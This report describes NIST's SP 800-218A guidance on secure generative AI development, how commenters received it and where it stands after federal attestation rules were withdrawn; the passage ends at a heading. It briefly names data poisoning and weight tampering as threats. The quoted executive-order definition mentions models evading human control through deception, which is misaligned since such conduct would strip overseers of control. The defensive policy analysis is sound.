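# How NIST's secure development guidance for generative AI (SP 800-218A) was received, and where it stands since Executive Order 14110 was revoked

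## What SP 800-218A is and who wrote it

Special Publication 800-218A is a set of recommendations for developing AI models securely. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards and guidance, published it in July 2024. It covers generative AI (models that produce text, images, audio and other content) and "dual-use foundation models". President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used that term for broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety. The publication, known as a Community Profile or simply the Profile, adds AI-specific advice to the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), NIST's general guidance on building secure software, and makes little sense without that framework. Private organizations can choose whether to use the Profile.

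### The framework underneath

NIST published the first version of the SSDF in April 2020. The current final version, 1.1, dates from February 2022. Few of the standard methods for organizing a software project deal with security in any detail, so Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson (2022), in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1*, gathered practices from existing industry and government documents that a developer can add to whatever method it already uses. They sorted the practices into four groups, whose two-letter codes recur throughout the Profile:

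- Prepare the Organization (PO): set security requirements, assign roles, train staff, and secure the tools and machines that developers work on.
- Protect the Software (PS): guard code against theft and tampering, and give customers a way to check that a release is genuine.
- Produce Well-Secured Software (PW): design, write, review and test software so that releases contain few vulnerabilities.
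- Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV): find the flaws that remain, fix them, and trace their causes so that they do not come back.

Within each group, a practice is a goal and a task is an action that serves it. For example, PO.1 is the practice of defining security requirements, and its third task, PO.1.3, is to tell outside suppliers of software components what those requirements are. The SSDF gives a few sample ways to carry out each task, none of them compulsory. For PO.1.3, these include writing the requirements into contracts and having suppliers attest that they meet them.

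Souppaya and his co-authors deliberately specified outcomes and left methods open because they wanted a framework that would suit organizations of any size, working in any programming language. They expected each organization to pick the practices that fit its risks and budget, and they warned against treating the SSDF as a checklist. A team that uses no compiler, for example, can skip the practice on configuring compilers. The Profile inherits this approach, along with the generality that some of its critics object to.

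A Community Profile builds on the SSDF's practices and tasks for one use case. It may add recommendations, examples or references, but the reader still needs the SSDF itself for the general advice. On its *Secure Software Development Framework* project page, last updated in April 2026, NIST invited outside groups to submit their own Profiles and said it knew of none so far.

An AI model is software and shares most of the risks of other software. In *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) argue that AI still needs a supplement because it blurs the line between code and data. A model's behavior depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and therefore on the training data, which may come from unknown or untrusted sources. An attacker who can alter the weights or the data can change what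 the system does without touching its source code. Users also control these systems in ordinary language, so a cleverly worded query can work as an attack. Some models are also too complex for anyone to inspect thoroughly.

Record-keeping is also harder. Developers can track versions of the source code that defines a model's architecture in the usual way, but the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning, and nobody can fully trace what went into them. Booth and colleagues advise developers to apply secure practices as fully as possible and document any gaps.

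### From executive order to final text

The Profile began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Section 4.1.a required NIST to develop a "companion resource" to the SSDF for generative AI and dual-use foundation models. NIST had 270 days to do this, according to *Artificial intelligence executive order directs NIST to develop ‘companion’ resource* (Friedman, 2023), a report in the trade publication Inside Cybersecurity.

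NIST gathered ideas at a half-day virtual workshop on 17 January 2024. Akin's *NIST Hosts Workshop on Secure AI Software Development* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists speakers from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the trade association BSA, the AI security company HiddenLayer, and IBM, Google, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. Three sessions covered the security challenges of large language models, their secure development, and their secure use. Speakers stressed what AI security has in common with existing cloud and "big data" security, and argued for looking at the whole system, not just the model.

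The format was still undecided at that point. *Secure Use of LLMs and Gen AI Systems* (Beveridge, 2024), a slide deck from one of the speakers, reproduces the questions NIST had put to participants. The agency asked what changes, if any, SSDF 1.1 needed, and whether something other than a Profile would meet the order's requirement more effectively while staying flexible and technology-neutral. NIST chose a Profile and left version 1.1 in force unchanged.

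On the day of the workshop, NIST planned to publish a draft in March and the final text in July (Friedman 2024, *NIST plans to publish companion guide to secure software framework for comment*). The draft slipped to 29 April, and Booth and colleagues took comments on it until 2 June. The final version appeared on 26 July, 270 days after the order, which left NIST less than eight weeks to deal with the comments. Anything a company or trade group wrote during the comment period therefore concerns the April draft, not the final text.

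### How to read the table

Most of the Profile is a table with one row for each of its 48 tasks, which are grouped under 20 practices. Forty-two tasks come from SSDF 1.1, a few with altered wording, and six are new.

The Profile rates 21 tasks as high priority, meaning that they are critically important to the security of AI model development compared with other tasks. It rates 22 as medium, meaning that they directly support that security, and five as low, meaning that they are good practice but generally no more important than most other tasks. The SSDF has no such ratings and states that its tasks are not in order of priority. The Profile's ratings are only suggestions, and Booth and colleagues expect organizations to replace them with their own.

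The AI-specific advice sits in the next column, as short numbered items. An item marked R is a recommendation, something the organization should do. C marks a consideration, something it should think about doing, and N marks a note that only gives information. Adding the item's label to the task's number produces a unique identifier. PO.1.2, for instance, is the task of documenting the security requirements that an organization's own software must meet, and it carries one item of each type:

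- PO.1.2.R1 recommends that the organization's policies support all current security requirements specific to AI model development.
- PO.1.2.C1 suggests reusing or expanding the existing policy for classifying data.
- PO.1.2.N1 points out that documentation can take the form of data, model or system cards, which are short descriptions of a dataset, a model or a whole system.

The difference between R and C can matter a good deal. Under PS.1.1, on storing code securely, Booth and colleagues recommend (R) that people have only indirect access to model weights, but they list cutting off all human access only as a consideration (C). Ten of the 48 tasks have no AI-specific items, so readers refer to the SSDF for those.

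The last column links most tasks to passages in three other documents: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and a list of the top ten vulnerabilities in language-model applications published by OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security.

The six new tasks, which the authors tag "Not part of SSDF 1.1", mostly concern things that ordinary software projects do not have:

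| Task | What the developer does | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| PO.5.3 | Continuously monitor how software runs and behaves in development environments, to catch suspicious activity | High |
| PS.1.2 | Protect training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning data from unauthorized access and changes | High |
| PS.1.3 | Protect model weights and configuration parameters in the same way | High |
| PW.3.1 | Check data for poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before using it | High |
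| PW.3.2 | Track where data came from, and record which data have no known origin | Medium |
| PW.3.3 | Include adversarial samples (inputs built to fool a model) in training and testing data | Medium |

The last three make up PW.3, the only wholly new practice, which is meant to keep data that could harm a model's security out of training and testing. The main threat is data poisoning, which means planting examples in a dataset so that a model trained on it will misbehave. SP 800-218A acknowledges that developers cannot always verify where data came from, so PW.3.2 also covers recording the gaps.

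PS.1.3 gives the most specific guidance. Developers should keep model weights separate from training data, monitor the weights continuously, and restrict access to people and services that need it. They should also add protections in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, digital signatures, approval by more than one person, or computers cut off from any network.

In the original SSDF, PW.3 was a practice that NIST merged into PW.4 in 2021, retiring the number. The Profile reuses the number for a new practice about checking data. A reference to PW.3.1 in an older document therefore means the task about outside suppliers, which is now PO.1.3.

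### Whom it is for and what it leaves out

The Profile has three main audiences. AI model producers develop their own generative AI or dual-use foundation models, AI system producers build software on top of such models, and AI system acquirers buy products or services that use them. Because these roles can fall to different companies, Booth and colleagues suggest that the parties agree on who is responsible for each task and how each will attest to doing its part. For acquirers, the Profile mainly provides a shared vocabulary for describing their needs to suppliers.

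SP 800-218A uses the definition of "dual-use foundation model" in Executive Order 14110. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and applies across a wide range of contexts. It also performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards against such uses still meets the definition.

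SP 800-218A covers model development, which includes finding data, designing, training, fine-tuning and evaluating a model, and building it into other software. It excludes deploying and operating the finished system, even though NIST had given a third of the workshop's discussion time to secure use. However, it also recommends logging and analyzing all of a model's inputs and outputs to detect security problems (RV.1.1.R1), which seems hard to do without involving operation.

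The Profile also covers securing the data that goes into a model, but not the rest of data governance. It deals only with cybersecurity and refers readers to other guidance for privacy, intellectual property, bias and other risks. PW.3.1 does include bias among the things to look for when checking data, but the stated aim of the practice it belongs to is the model's security. The Profile treats code written by people and code generated by AI the same way, on the assumption that developers should check all code before use.

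### The authors

Six people wrote the Profile. Harold Booth (the first-named author), Murugiah Souppaya, Apostol Vassilev and Michael Ogata worked at NIST. Martin Stanley was at CISA, and Karen Scarfone worked for her own firm, Scarfone Cybersecurity. Vassilev was also the first author of the taxonomy of machine-learning attacks that the Profile draws on.

Souppaya is also the first-named author of SSDF 1.1, the framework that the Profile adapts, which he wrote with Scarfone and Donna Dodson. He has since left NIST. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), the draft of the next version, still names him as an author but marks him as a former employee, and it lists Booth, Ogata and Karen Kent as responsible for the changes. Kent has the same ORCID number, a personal identifier for researchers, as the Karen Scarfone of the earlier documents,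 so all three people behind the revision had also worked on the Profile.

The Profile does not identify who wrote each part, so its recommendations should be attributed to the group and to NIST, not to Souppaya personally. He appears to have made no public comments of his own about it. The agenda in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) lists Booth, Vassilev and Stanley on a January 2026 panel whose topics included the Profile.

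## Is the guidance detailed enough?

SP 800-218A gives fairly concrete advice on a few subjects, mainly model weights and training data, and very general advice on most others. Defenders of that balance think broad, adaptable guidance suits a field whose methods are still changing. Critics want more detail on how to carry out the advice and who should do it. Most of the public argument is about the April 2024 draft, and many of the participants had a commercial interest in the outcome.

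### Who commented on the draft

NIST (2024) lists at least 25 organizations and individuals that sent comments. They include Google, IBM, OpenAI and Oracle, two trade associations (BSA and the Information Technology Industry Council), and several security companies, including HiddenLayer, Protect AI, Noma Security and Kaspersky. A few are from outside these groups, such as Control AI, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI, and Conjecture, an AI safety company. Three are private individuals. None is a university or an open-source security group, although Johns Hopkins University is on NIST's list for another of the four AI drafts released the same day.

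The Profile seems to have attracted less interest than its companion documents. The Software & Information Industry Association, which has nearly 400 member companies, focused its comments on two of the other drafts (*Request for Comments on Draft Documents Responsive to NIST's Assignments*, 2024).

### The case for general advice

BSA (2024) asked NIST to keep its risk-based approach because organizations can apply it flexibly to varied uses. BSA represents software companies that would have to carry out the recommendations. *Business Software Alliance Response to the Initial Public Draft* lists IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle among BSA's members in January 2026. Flexible guidance lets such companies choose their methods and control much of the cost.

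Other reasons for keeping the guidance general do not depend on that interest. Booth and colleagues describe AI development as "much more of an art than an exact science", and detailed instructions could soon become outdated or lead developers to measures that do not fit their systems. Miller (2024) reports in *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order* that NIST similarly warned, in its draft plan for AI standards, against standards that run ahead of the underlying science.

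In the same article, Helen Toner, then director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the four drafts did not aim to be comprehensive or to solve the problems they described. Toner said they were "laying more bricks in the wall" by giving people shared terms and concepts. Toner also thought NIST had done well given its lack of money and staff and the White House's deadline. Toner did not assess the Profile's level of detail separately from the other drafts.

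Industry groups also object when NIST is specific. The companion draft on managing generative AI's risks marked more than 315 actions as "foundational", meaning the minimum an organization should do. SIIA replied that not every system or company needed all of them, and worried about the burden on small and medium-sized businesses. The Profile largely avoids that complaint because its 48 tasks are adaptable and it sets no compulsory minimum.

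### What commenters wanted added

OpenPolicy (2024), a company that helps technology firms engage with policymakers, commented on the draft almost line by line. It commended NIST's leadership and called the practices valuable, but argued that writing down security controls is not enough unless organizations can apply them at scale and measure whether they have done so. To address this, it called for automated tools that detect and respond to threats in real time, and for automated compliance using OSCAL, a machine-readable format for security controls that NIST developed. It also asked NIST to combine automated tools with human testers in red teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) and to separate tests for security flaws from tests for harms such as bias.

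OpenPolicy proposed about 40 changes of wording, many of which only add a mention of tools. Where the draft suggested scanning the code of AI models, for example, OpenPolicy proposed adding "leveraging scanning tools", which would not tell a developer how to scan a model. OpenPolicy also had an interest in the matter. Its letter names ten companies it works with, including the AI security firms HiddenLayer, Lasso and Cranium, and points out that innovative companies and startups make many of the technologies the guidance calls for.

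The Messaging Malware Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group, an industry association with more than 200 member institutions, submitted its comments on 29 May, according to M3AAWG. It welcomed the consultation but singled out nothing in the draft for praise. M3AAWG made four main requests:

- Frame the document around an AI development life cycle, to bring out the steps that ordinary software development lacks.
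- Give further guidance on using AI as a tool for writing software, including its risks.
- Add a note on the large-scale effects of AI systems on organizations, people and society.
- Say more about supply chains, in this document or another.

M3AAWG called the last of these essential because most organizations will buy AI models or systems from others. It also asked whether the recommendations applied to supply chains, to the resulting products, or to both.

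IBM asked for "a clear delineation of the roles and responsibilities for developers and deployers" across the Profile's practices (quoted in Livesay, 2024, *IBM to NIST*). This request concerns a different kind of detail from OpenPolicy's. A recommendation can describe a technique precisely and still be hard to use if a model's developer and its customer each expect the other to carry it out.

One participant in an online discussion of the drafts suggested that developers should document why they chose their AI models and hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as how quickly a model adjusts to its data). Another complained that the draft never mentioned that releasing a dual-use model could itself be dangerous, or that developers should evaluate a model's effects before use. That objection, like M3AAWG's request for a note on society, is about scope, so more detail on cybersecurity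 would not have addressed it.

### What changed in the final version

OpenPolicy's letter reproduces almost all of the draft's table, so it is possible to compare the draft with the final text. The copy omits one task (PS.2.1) and may have other gaps, which means that an item missing from it is probably new, but not certainly. On that basis, NIST added more than 20 AI-specific items between April and July. The most relevant changes are these:

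| Task | April draft | Final text | Who had asked for something similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS.3.1 | Track versions of the tools used to create datasets and train models | Also keep the reasons for choosing a model, and a record of the whole training process | A participant in the online discussion |
| PW.3.1 and PW.3.2 | Verify and track the origin of all data | Do so when the origin is known, and record which data have no known origin | BSA |
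| RV.2.2 | Be prepared to return to an earlier model | Set criteria and processes for when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier version | BSA |
| RV.1.1 | Tell users of AI models how to report problems | Same advice, with a note that "users" means AI system producers and acquirers | BSA; IBM, on roles in general |
| PO.4.1 | Consider human approval for some security checks | Also put controls in place throughout the AI development life cycle | M3AAWG |

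BSA's requests matched NIST's changes most closely. According to its published summary, BSA asked NIST to revise the advice on data provenance and on reverting to earlier models, and to acknowledge that different roles affect how organizations report security issues. NIST changed the text in all three places. Other submissions may have raised the same points, so the match does not prove that BSA caused the changes.

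The revisions made the guidance easier to satisfy in some places and harder in others. NIST dropped a demand on provenance that many developers could not meet, but asked them to document the gaps. The rollback advice became more demanding, since developers now need criteria for a rollback as well as being ready to perform one. In PW.2.1, on reviewing a software design, NIST changed "and/or" to "and", so the final version calls for review by both an independent person and an automated process, while the draft would have accepted either.

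The recommendation to document model selection, PS.3.1.R2, appears to be new. It is close to the suggestion in the online discussion, although it does not mention hyperparameters. The participant who made the suggestion wanted it under PS.1.3, the high-priority task on protecting model weights, but NIST put its recommendation under a low-priority task on archiving releases. The wording does not show whether NIST had seen the suggestion or reached the same idea another way.

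NIST adopted none of OpenPolicy's rewordings in the final text. It kept "periodic" audits where OpenPolicy wanted continuous ones, and did not add automated agents to the list of threats. The final text does address some of the letter's broader themes more fully than the draft did. PO.5.1, on separating and protecting development environments, grew from one recommendation to six. Two of the new ones call for continuous monitoring of training activity and for passwords or keys left in readable form.

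IBM and M3AAWG got only part of what they wanted. The final table has no column assigning tasks to model producers, system producers or acquirers. Booth and colleagues kept the general software life cycle for consistency with the SSDF and encouraged readers to adapt it to any machine-learning life cycle they use. They added neither a section on supply chains nor guidance on AI coding tools.

### Two recommendations compared

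Some rows of SP 800-218A give developers less detail than others about how to do what it recommends. For example, PO.3.1.R1 and PS.1.3.R4 differ greatly in detail, though both belong to high-priority tasks.

In PO.3.1.R1, Booth and colleagues recommend planning automated toolchains (linked sets of tools for building and checking software) that secure AI model development and reduce human effort. The first recommendation under the next task, PO.3.2, is to execute that plan. Neither recommendation names a tool or explains which threats the tools should counter. A note refers the reader to other parts of the table for types of tools, and some rows there do help, such as PW.4.4, which recommends scanning acquired models for vulnerabilities and malicious content. The original SSDF also gives examples for PO.3.1, such as sorting toolchains into categories and specifying which tools each category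 must include, but these are not about AI. The wording of PO.3.1.R1 did not change between the draft and the final version.

The five protections for model weights that PS.1.3.R4 gives as examples each do a different job:

- Encryption makes stolen weights useless to a thief who lacks the key.
- A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. If someone alters the weights, the fingerprint no longer matches.
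- A digital signature also lets a recipient check who approved the file.
- Multi-party authorization prevents one person from acting alone.
- An air-gapped environment has no connection to outside networks, which makes remote theft much harder.

The draft listed only encryption, multi-party authorization and air-gapped environments, which mainly guard against unauthorized access. The final version added hashes and signatures, which developers can use to detect tampering. This matters for companies that publish their weights, because they don't need to keep the weights secret but still need users to receive a genuine copy.

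A security team could start work from this list but could not tell from it when they had done enough, because the protections need only be "risk-proportionate" and the text does not say which models justify which measures. A company that signs its weights and stores them on an ordinary cloud server could say it had followed PS.1.3.R4, and so could one that keeps them on an isolated machine and requires three people to approve access.

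Other rows fall in between. PW.3.1.R2 lists eight methods for analyzing and altering data, from anomaly detection to noise reduction, but doesn't specify which would catch deliberately poisoned examples. Under PW.5.1.R1, developers should expand secure coding practices "to include AI technology-specific considerations", which adds almost nothing to the Profile's purpose. But the next two recommendations in that row are quite practical. Developers should log and validate a model's inputs and outputs, and encode them so they cannot run as unauthorized code.

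The complaint about missing methods is therefore right about much of the table, but not all of the document is vague. The Profile is most useful for identifying what needs protection and least useful for judging whether the protection is adequate.

### The missing implementation examples

Booth and colleagues address the level of detail in two passages of the final text. In the first, they repeat the SSDF's warning that the Profile is "not a checklist to follow" and that organizations should choose what suits them. This explains why the Profile does not prescribe one method for everyone, but not why so many rows offer no sample methods, since optional examples would not turn the document into a checklist.

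In the second passage, NIST largely concedes the point. It says that its recommendations and considerations describe the "what", and that it was considering adding a column of implementation examples to describe options for the "how". Each example would be a single sentence suggesting a way to accomplish all or part of a task. NIST invited readers to send in suggestions.

The column has not appeared. NIST's publication history for the document by Booth and colleagues lists only the April 2024 draft and the July 2024 final. NIST's *There's Still Time to Comment! Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* announces new and improved examples, but these are part of a draft update of the general framework.

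Few published sources judge how specific the final Profile is. In 2024, the Printer Working Group, an industry standards body, produced slides that restate the text by Booth and colleagues almost word for word, without assessing it. In March 2026, organizations advising NIST on the security of AI agents cited SP 800-218A among other frameworks, according to the Technology Policy Institute (2026). Those citations don't show whether the organizations found it detailed enough.

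Jason Stanley makes a fuller version of the argument about a different document, NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, which applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. In *Thoughts on NIST's Draft Cybersecurity Framework Profile for AI*, he supports NIST's preference for technology-neutral guidance but thinks teams also need a narrow intermediate layer that translates broad outcomes into concrete expectations for the systems they deploy. The implementation examples could have served a similar purpose in SP 800-218A. Feedback on the profile led NIST to devote a working session in May to its usability (NIST, 2026).

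Some of the missing detail may come from a project on "control overlays", which are sets of security controls selected and adapted for a particular kind of system. Slides for a January 2026 NIST workshop list the project, which covers AI agents, large language models, and systems for prediction and classification (NIST, 2026). The overlays could give developers more specific measures, though developers would have to consult them alongside the Profile and the SSDF.

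## Does voluntary guidance have any force?

No private company has to follow SP 800-218A, and NIST cannot punish one that ignores it. Its recommendations can still become binding if a customer writes them into a contract or a government makes them a condition of doing business. From September 2022 to January 2026, federal policy required agencies to use only software whose makers promised to follow parts of the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), on which SP 800-218A builds, but that promise never covered the AI tasks in SP 800-218A.

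### The arguments for and against

Booth and colleagues defend the Profile's flexibility by arguing that not every task suits every organization. The Profile also gives buyers and sellers a shared vocabulary, which is useful even if no rule requires it. The authors accept comments at any time, and NIST can revise guidance more easily than a regulation because guidance needs no formal rulemaking, but it has not revised the Profile since publishing it.

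Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, has made a similar argument about software security in general. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) wrote that no "one-size-fits-all method" exists and that each agency should judge suppliers against its own risks. He also argued that the previous administration's uniform requirements had rewarded compliance over real investment in security. The memo does not discuss the Profile.

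The main argument against voluntary guidance is that nobody checks whether developers follow it. President Biden gave this argument some support in Executive Order 14144, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). According to the order, some companies that sold software to the government had committed to security practices but left well-known, exploitable flaws unfixed. Sonar's *What NIST should know when updating the SSDF for AI* argues that the next SSDF should make automated, independent verification mandatory because AI models cannot reliably certify their own output. Sonar sells tools that check code, so it would probably benefit from such a rule.

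Both criticisms are about the SSDF or promises based on it, but the problem is at least as serious for the Profile, which asks for no promise. The Profile suggests under PO.3.3 that developers produce records of their security work, such as attestations that training data is intact and comes from a known source, but developers can keep those records to themselves.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Vought and the Profile object to imposing the same practices on everyone, while Biden's order and Sonar focus on whether companies do what they say. A customer could let a developer choose its own practices and still demand evidence that it follows them.

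### How the SSDF became an obligation

It took four steps to turn NIST's advice into a supplier's signed statement:

1. In May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on cybersecurity. He told NIST to identify practices for securing the software supply chain, and told OMB to make agencies comply with them. NIST's response included SSDF 1.1.
2. In September 2022 OMB's director set out the rule for agencies in a memo known as M-22-18. Young (2022), in *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain*, told them to use only software from producers that could attest to following specified practices from NIST's guidance.
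3. In March 2024 OMB and the cybersecurity agency CISA released a common form for these attestations, according to CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* (2024).
4. The supplier's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signed the form and submitted it to the government.

The Department of Energy's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* (2024), its version of the common form, required the signer to state that the company consistently used the listed practices, such as separating and protecting the environments where it builds software. The company had to tell agencies if it stopped using them, and its attestation also covered future versions of the product. A willfully false statement could be a federal crime.

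A supplier that could not attest to every practice could still sell to the government. It had to identify the practices it did not follow, explain how it reduced the resulting risks, and submit a plan for closing the gaps. The Department of Commerce's *Procurement Memorandum 2024-08* (2024) gave the department's purchasing staff guidance on such plans. Suppliers could submit an assessment by an approved outside body in place of their own statement. A supplier's own statement was normally enough, but Young let agencies require an outside assessment for critical products.

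The duty also fell on agencies, not directly on suppliers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rules, did not formally require vendors to attest. CISA published the form but had no official role in checking the answers. Mondaq's *What Does CISA's Secure Software Development Form Mean for Contractors* explains that a new acquisition rule was still needed to make the agencies' internal duty part of the wider purchasing process. A supplier that refused to sign therefore risked losing federal customers but did not break a purchasing rule.

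### Whether the form covered AI

The form applied to AI products because they are software, but it did not include the Profile's AI-specific tasks. CISA and OMB released the form seven weeks before NIST published the draft Profile. The Department of Energy's version links its requirements to 31 of the 42 tasks in SSDF 1.1, but to none of the Profile's six new tasks, which include protecting model weights and checking training data.

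M-22-18 required agencies to comply with NIST's guidance and "any subsequent updates", but this doesn't appear to include the Profile. Young defined the guidance as the SSDF and a separate document on software supply chains, and the Profile supplements the SSDF without changing it. Suppliers also had to attest only to the practices itemized in the form.

Some of the form's general requirements could still help protect an AI model. A company had to encrypt sensitive data as far as practicable and monitor its development environments continuously, and it could reasonably apply both to model weights. But the form does not mention weights, and its requirement to keep records of origin covers code and software components but not training data.

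The form had another gap because it excluded third-party components. A company that built a chatbot on someone else's model would attest to the code it had written and to taking steps to reduce the risks of using outside components, but not to how the model's developer had trained the model or protected its weights. An agency could have added its own AI requirements in an addendum.

### The plan for checking, and its removal

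In January 2025, four days before leaving office, President Biden tried to make the attestations easier to verify. His order, EO 14144, called for contract language requiring suppliers to send CISA machine-readable attestations, supporting evidence, and a list of their civilian federal customers. CISA would check every attestation for completeness and test a sample against the evidence. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, would publish the test results and could refer attestations that failed to the Attorney General.

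EO 14144 also connected the form to future versions of the SSDF. After NIST finished its next update, OMB was to add selected practices to the requirements for agencies, and CISA was then to revise the form. AI practices could have reached suppliers this way if NIST had included them in the update.

President Trump removed both parts of the plan in June 2025 through Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (White House, 2025). The order kept the instruction to update the SSDF but dropped the steps for incorporating the update into the form.

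Analysts disagreed about whether the order ended the attestation requirement for contractors. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) reported that it did, and that the order encouraged contractors to adopt NIST guidance voluntarily. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concluded that the order removed only the planned additions and that agencies still had to collect attestations under the earlier system. The firm was right, because M-22-18, which required them, was still in force.

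OMB withdrew M-22-18 on 23 January 2026, along with M-23-16, a 2023 memo that updated it. The memo Vought issued in their place, M-26-05, requires agencies to keep an inventory of their software and hardware and to develop security policies that match their own risks and needs. Agencies may still use the old form, and they may write contracts that require vendors to provide, on request, a software bill of materials, which is a list of a product's components.

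M-26-05 offers the SSDF "and associated appendices" as an optional reference. It does not name SP 800-218A, which is a separate publication rather than an appendix to the SSDF. Even if an agency read the phrase as including SP 800-218A, the memo would not require the agency or its suppliers to use it.

### How lawyers and analysts judged the change

According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), many in the industry had seen the end of the formal rulemaking plan as a sign that the administration disliked the form. Kim and Rubin's *Cybersecurity Regulation in Flux* (2025) had already pointed to signs of softer cybersecurity regulation for domestic companies.

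Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) says that M-26-05 eliminated the government-wide mandate. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) similarly describes a move away from a standardized approach. A third law firm, Wiley, notes in *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that the old attestation had itself caused some uncertainty.

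In *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (Inside Government Contracts, 2026), lawyers at Covington advised suppliers not to treat the change as "a pass on software security". They pointed out that agencies can still demand attestations and lists of components, and that suppliers may need a long time to prepare. They were unsure whether agencies would develop their own processes, or how quickly.

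In discussing EO 14306, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might examine how well private companies could act without federal direction and resources, and how well agencies could manage threats from other countries.

Losing the form matters less for AI than for software in general, because the form never covered training data or model weights. Agencies can now write requirements that do, though they could already have added such requirements to the form. The disadvantage is that a supplier may face different requirements from each agency, or none from an agency that lacks the staff to write them.

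### An example: buying a chatbot

Suppose a federal agency wants a chatbot to answer questions from the public. A contractor offers to build one on a language model it licenses from another company. The agency worries that an attacker could alter the model, so it decides to use PS.1.3, the Profile's task on protecting model weights.

A contract that only required the contractor to "follow SP 800-218A" would achieve little, because the Profile lets organizations adapt or omit its recommendations. An agency would do better to turn the recommendations into specific duties. It might require the contractor to encrypt stored model weights, have two people approve any change to them before it is made, and digitally sign each new version. The agency would also need to specify what evidence it wants and how soon the contractor must report a breach.

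Under the kind of agreement that Booth and colleagues suggest for shared tasks, the duties would be as follows:

| Party | What it owes | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | A chatbot whose model has the agreed protections, with evidence and prompt notice of breaches | The agency |
| Model developer | The protections themselves, and evidence that they work | The contractor, if their license or a separate agreement says so |
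| Agency | Payment, and whatever notice or review the contract promises | The contractor |

The contractor is in the most difficult position. It may never hold the weights, in which case it cannot encrypt them and needs a matching promise from the developer. If the developer refuses, the contractor must find another model, negotiate different terms with the agency, or accept responsibility for something it does not control. If the developer breaks its promise, the agency would normally pursue the contractor, which could then pursue the developer. The agency would generally have no contract claim against the developer unless the two had a direct agreement.

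The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, has proposed a similar arrangement. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause that GSA released in March, would make a contractor that supplies another company's AI system responsible for that company's compliance. The government could suspend use of the system until the contractor resolved performance problems.

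GSA revised the draft in June. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) says the new version would still impose substantial obligations on contractors if GSA made it final. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that contractors gained some protections, including written notice and a chance to fix problems before the government ends a contract for cause.

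In its March draft, GSA asks for documentation consistent with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but cites neither the SSDF nor the Profile. The draft's security terms mainly protect the government's data, including users' questions and the answers they receive. An agency that wanted the PS.1.3 protections for a commercial model's weights would have to add them.

### Evidence that people use the Profile

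Some organizations have used the Profile as a reference. P-SSCRM's *SSDF-AI NIST Secure Software Development Practices for Gen AI version 1.1* matches the Profile's tasks to those in P-SSCRM, a framework for managing software supply chain risks. For example, it links PO.3.3 to producing attestations and PS.3.2 to delivering a software bill of materials. A company that already uses P-SSCRM can therefore find the related AI advice without reading the whole Profile.

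In one odd match, P-SSCRM lists all three of the Profile's data-checking tasks, PW.3.1 to PW.3.3, under security-related contract terms. The number PW.3.1 was previously used for a task about outside suppliers, which may explain part of the mismatch. A mapping makes the Profile easier to find and compare, but does not show that any developer carries out its tasks. The same is true of the citations by organizations advising NIST on AI agents.

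## What the revocation and Executive Order 14306 changed

When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, he cancelled the instruction that had led NIST to write SP 800-218A, but not the document itself. Less than five months later, in Executive Order 14306, he directed NIST to update the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), which SP 800-218A supplements. The order did not mention SP 800-218A. As a result, developers may soon have to use SP 800-218A with a version of the SSDF that it was not written for.

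### The revocation and the review

President Trump revoked EO 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of his predecessor's orders. NIST had published the final Profile six months earlier, and revoking the order did not automatically cancel what agencies had already produced under it.

Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, the president told his advisers on science and technology, AI, and national security to review, with agency heads, all actions taken under EO 14110. If an action conflicted with the new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI, the agency responsible was to suspend, revise or rescind it, as far as the law allowed. The order singled out two White House memos, on how agencies use and buy AI, for revision within 60 days, but did not name the Profile.

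The Profile fell within this review's scope because NIST wrote it to carry out EO 14110, but NIST still listed it as final in March 2026. The reviewers may have found no conflict, or may never have looked at it closely. They would have had little to remove because the Profile gives voluntary cybersecurity advice, whereas the two memos placed duties on agencies.

### Why NIST could keep it

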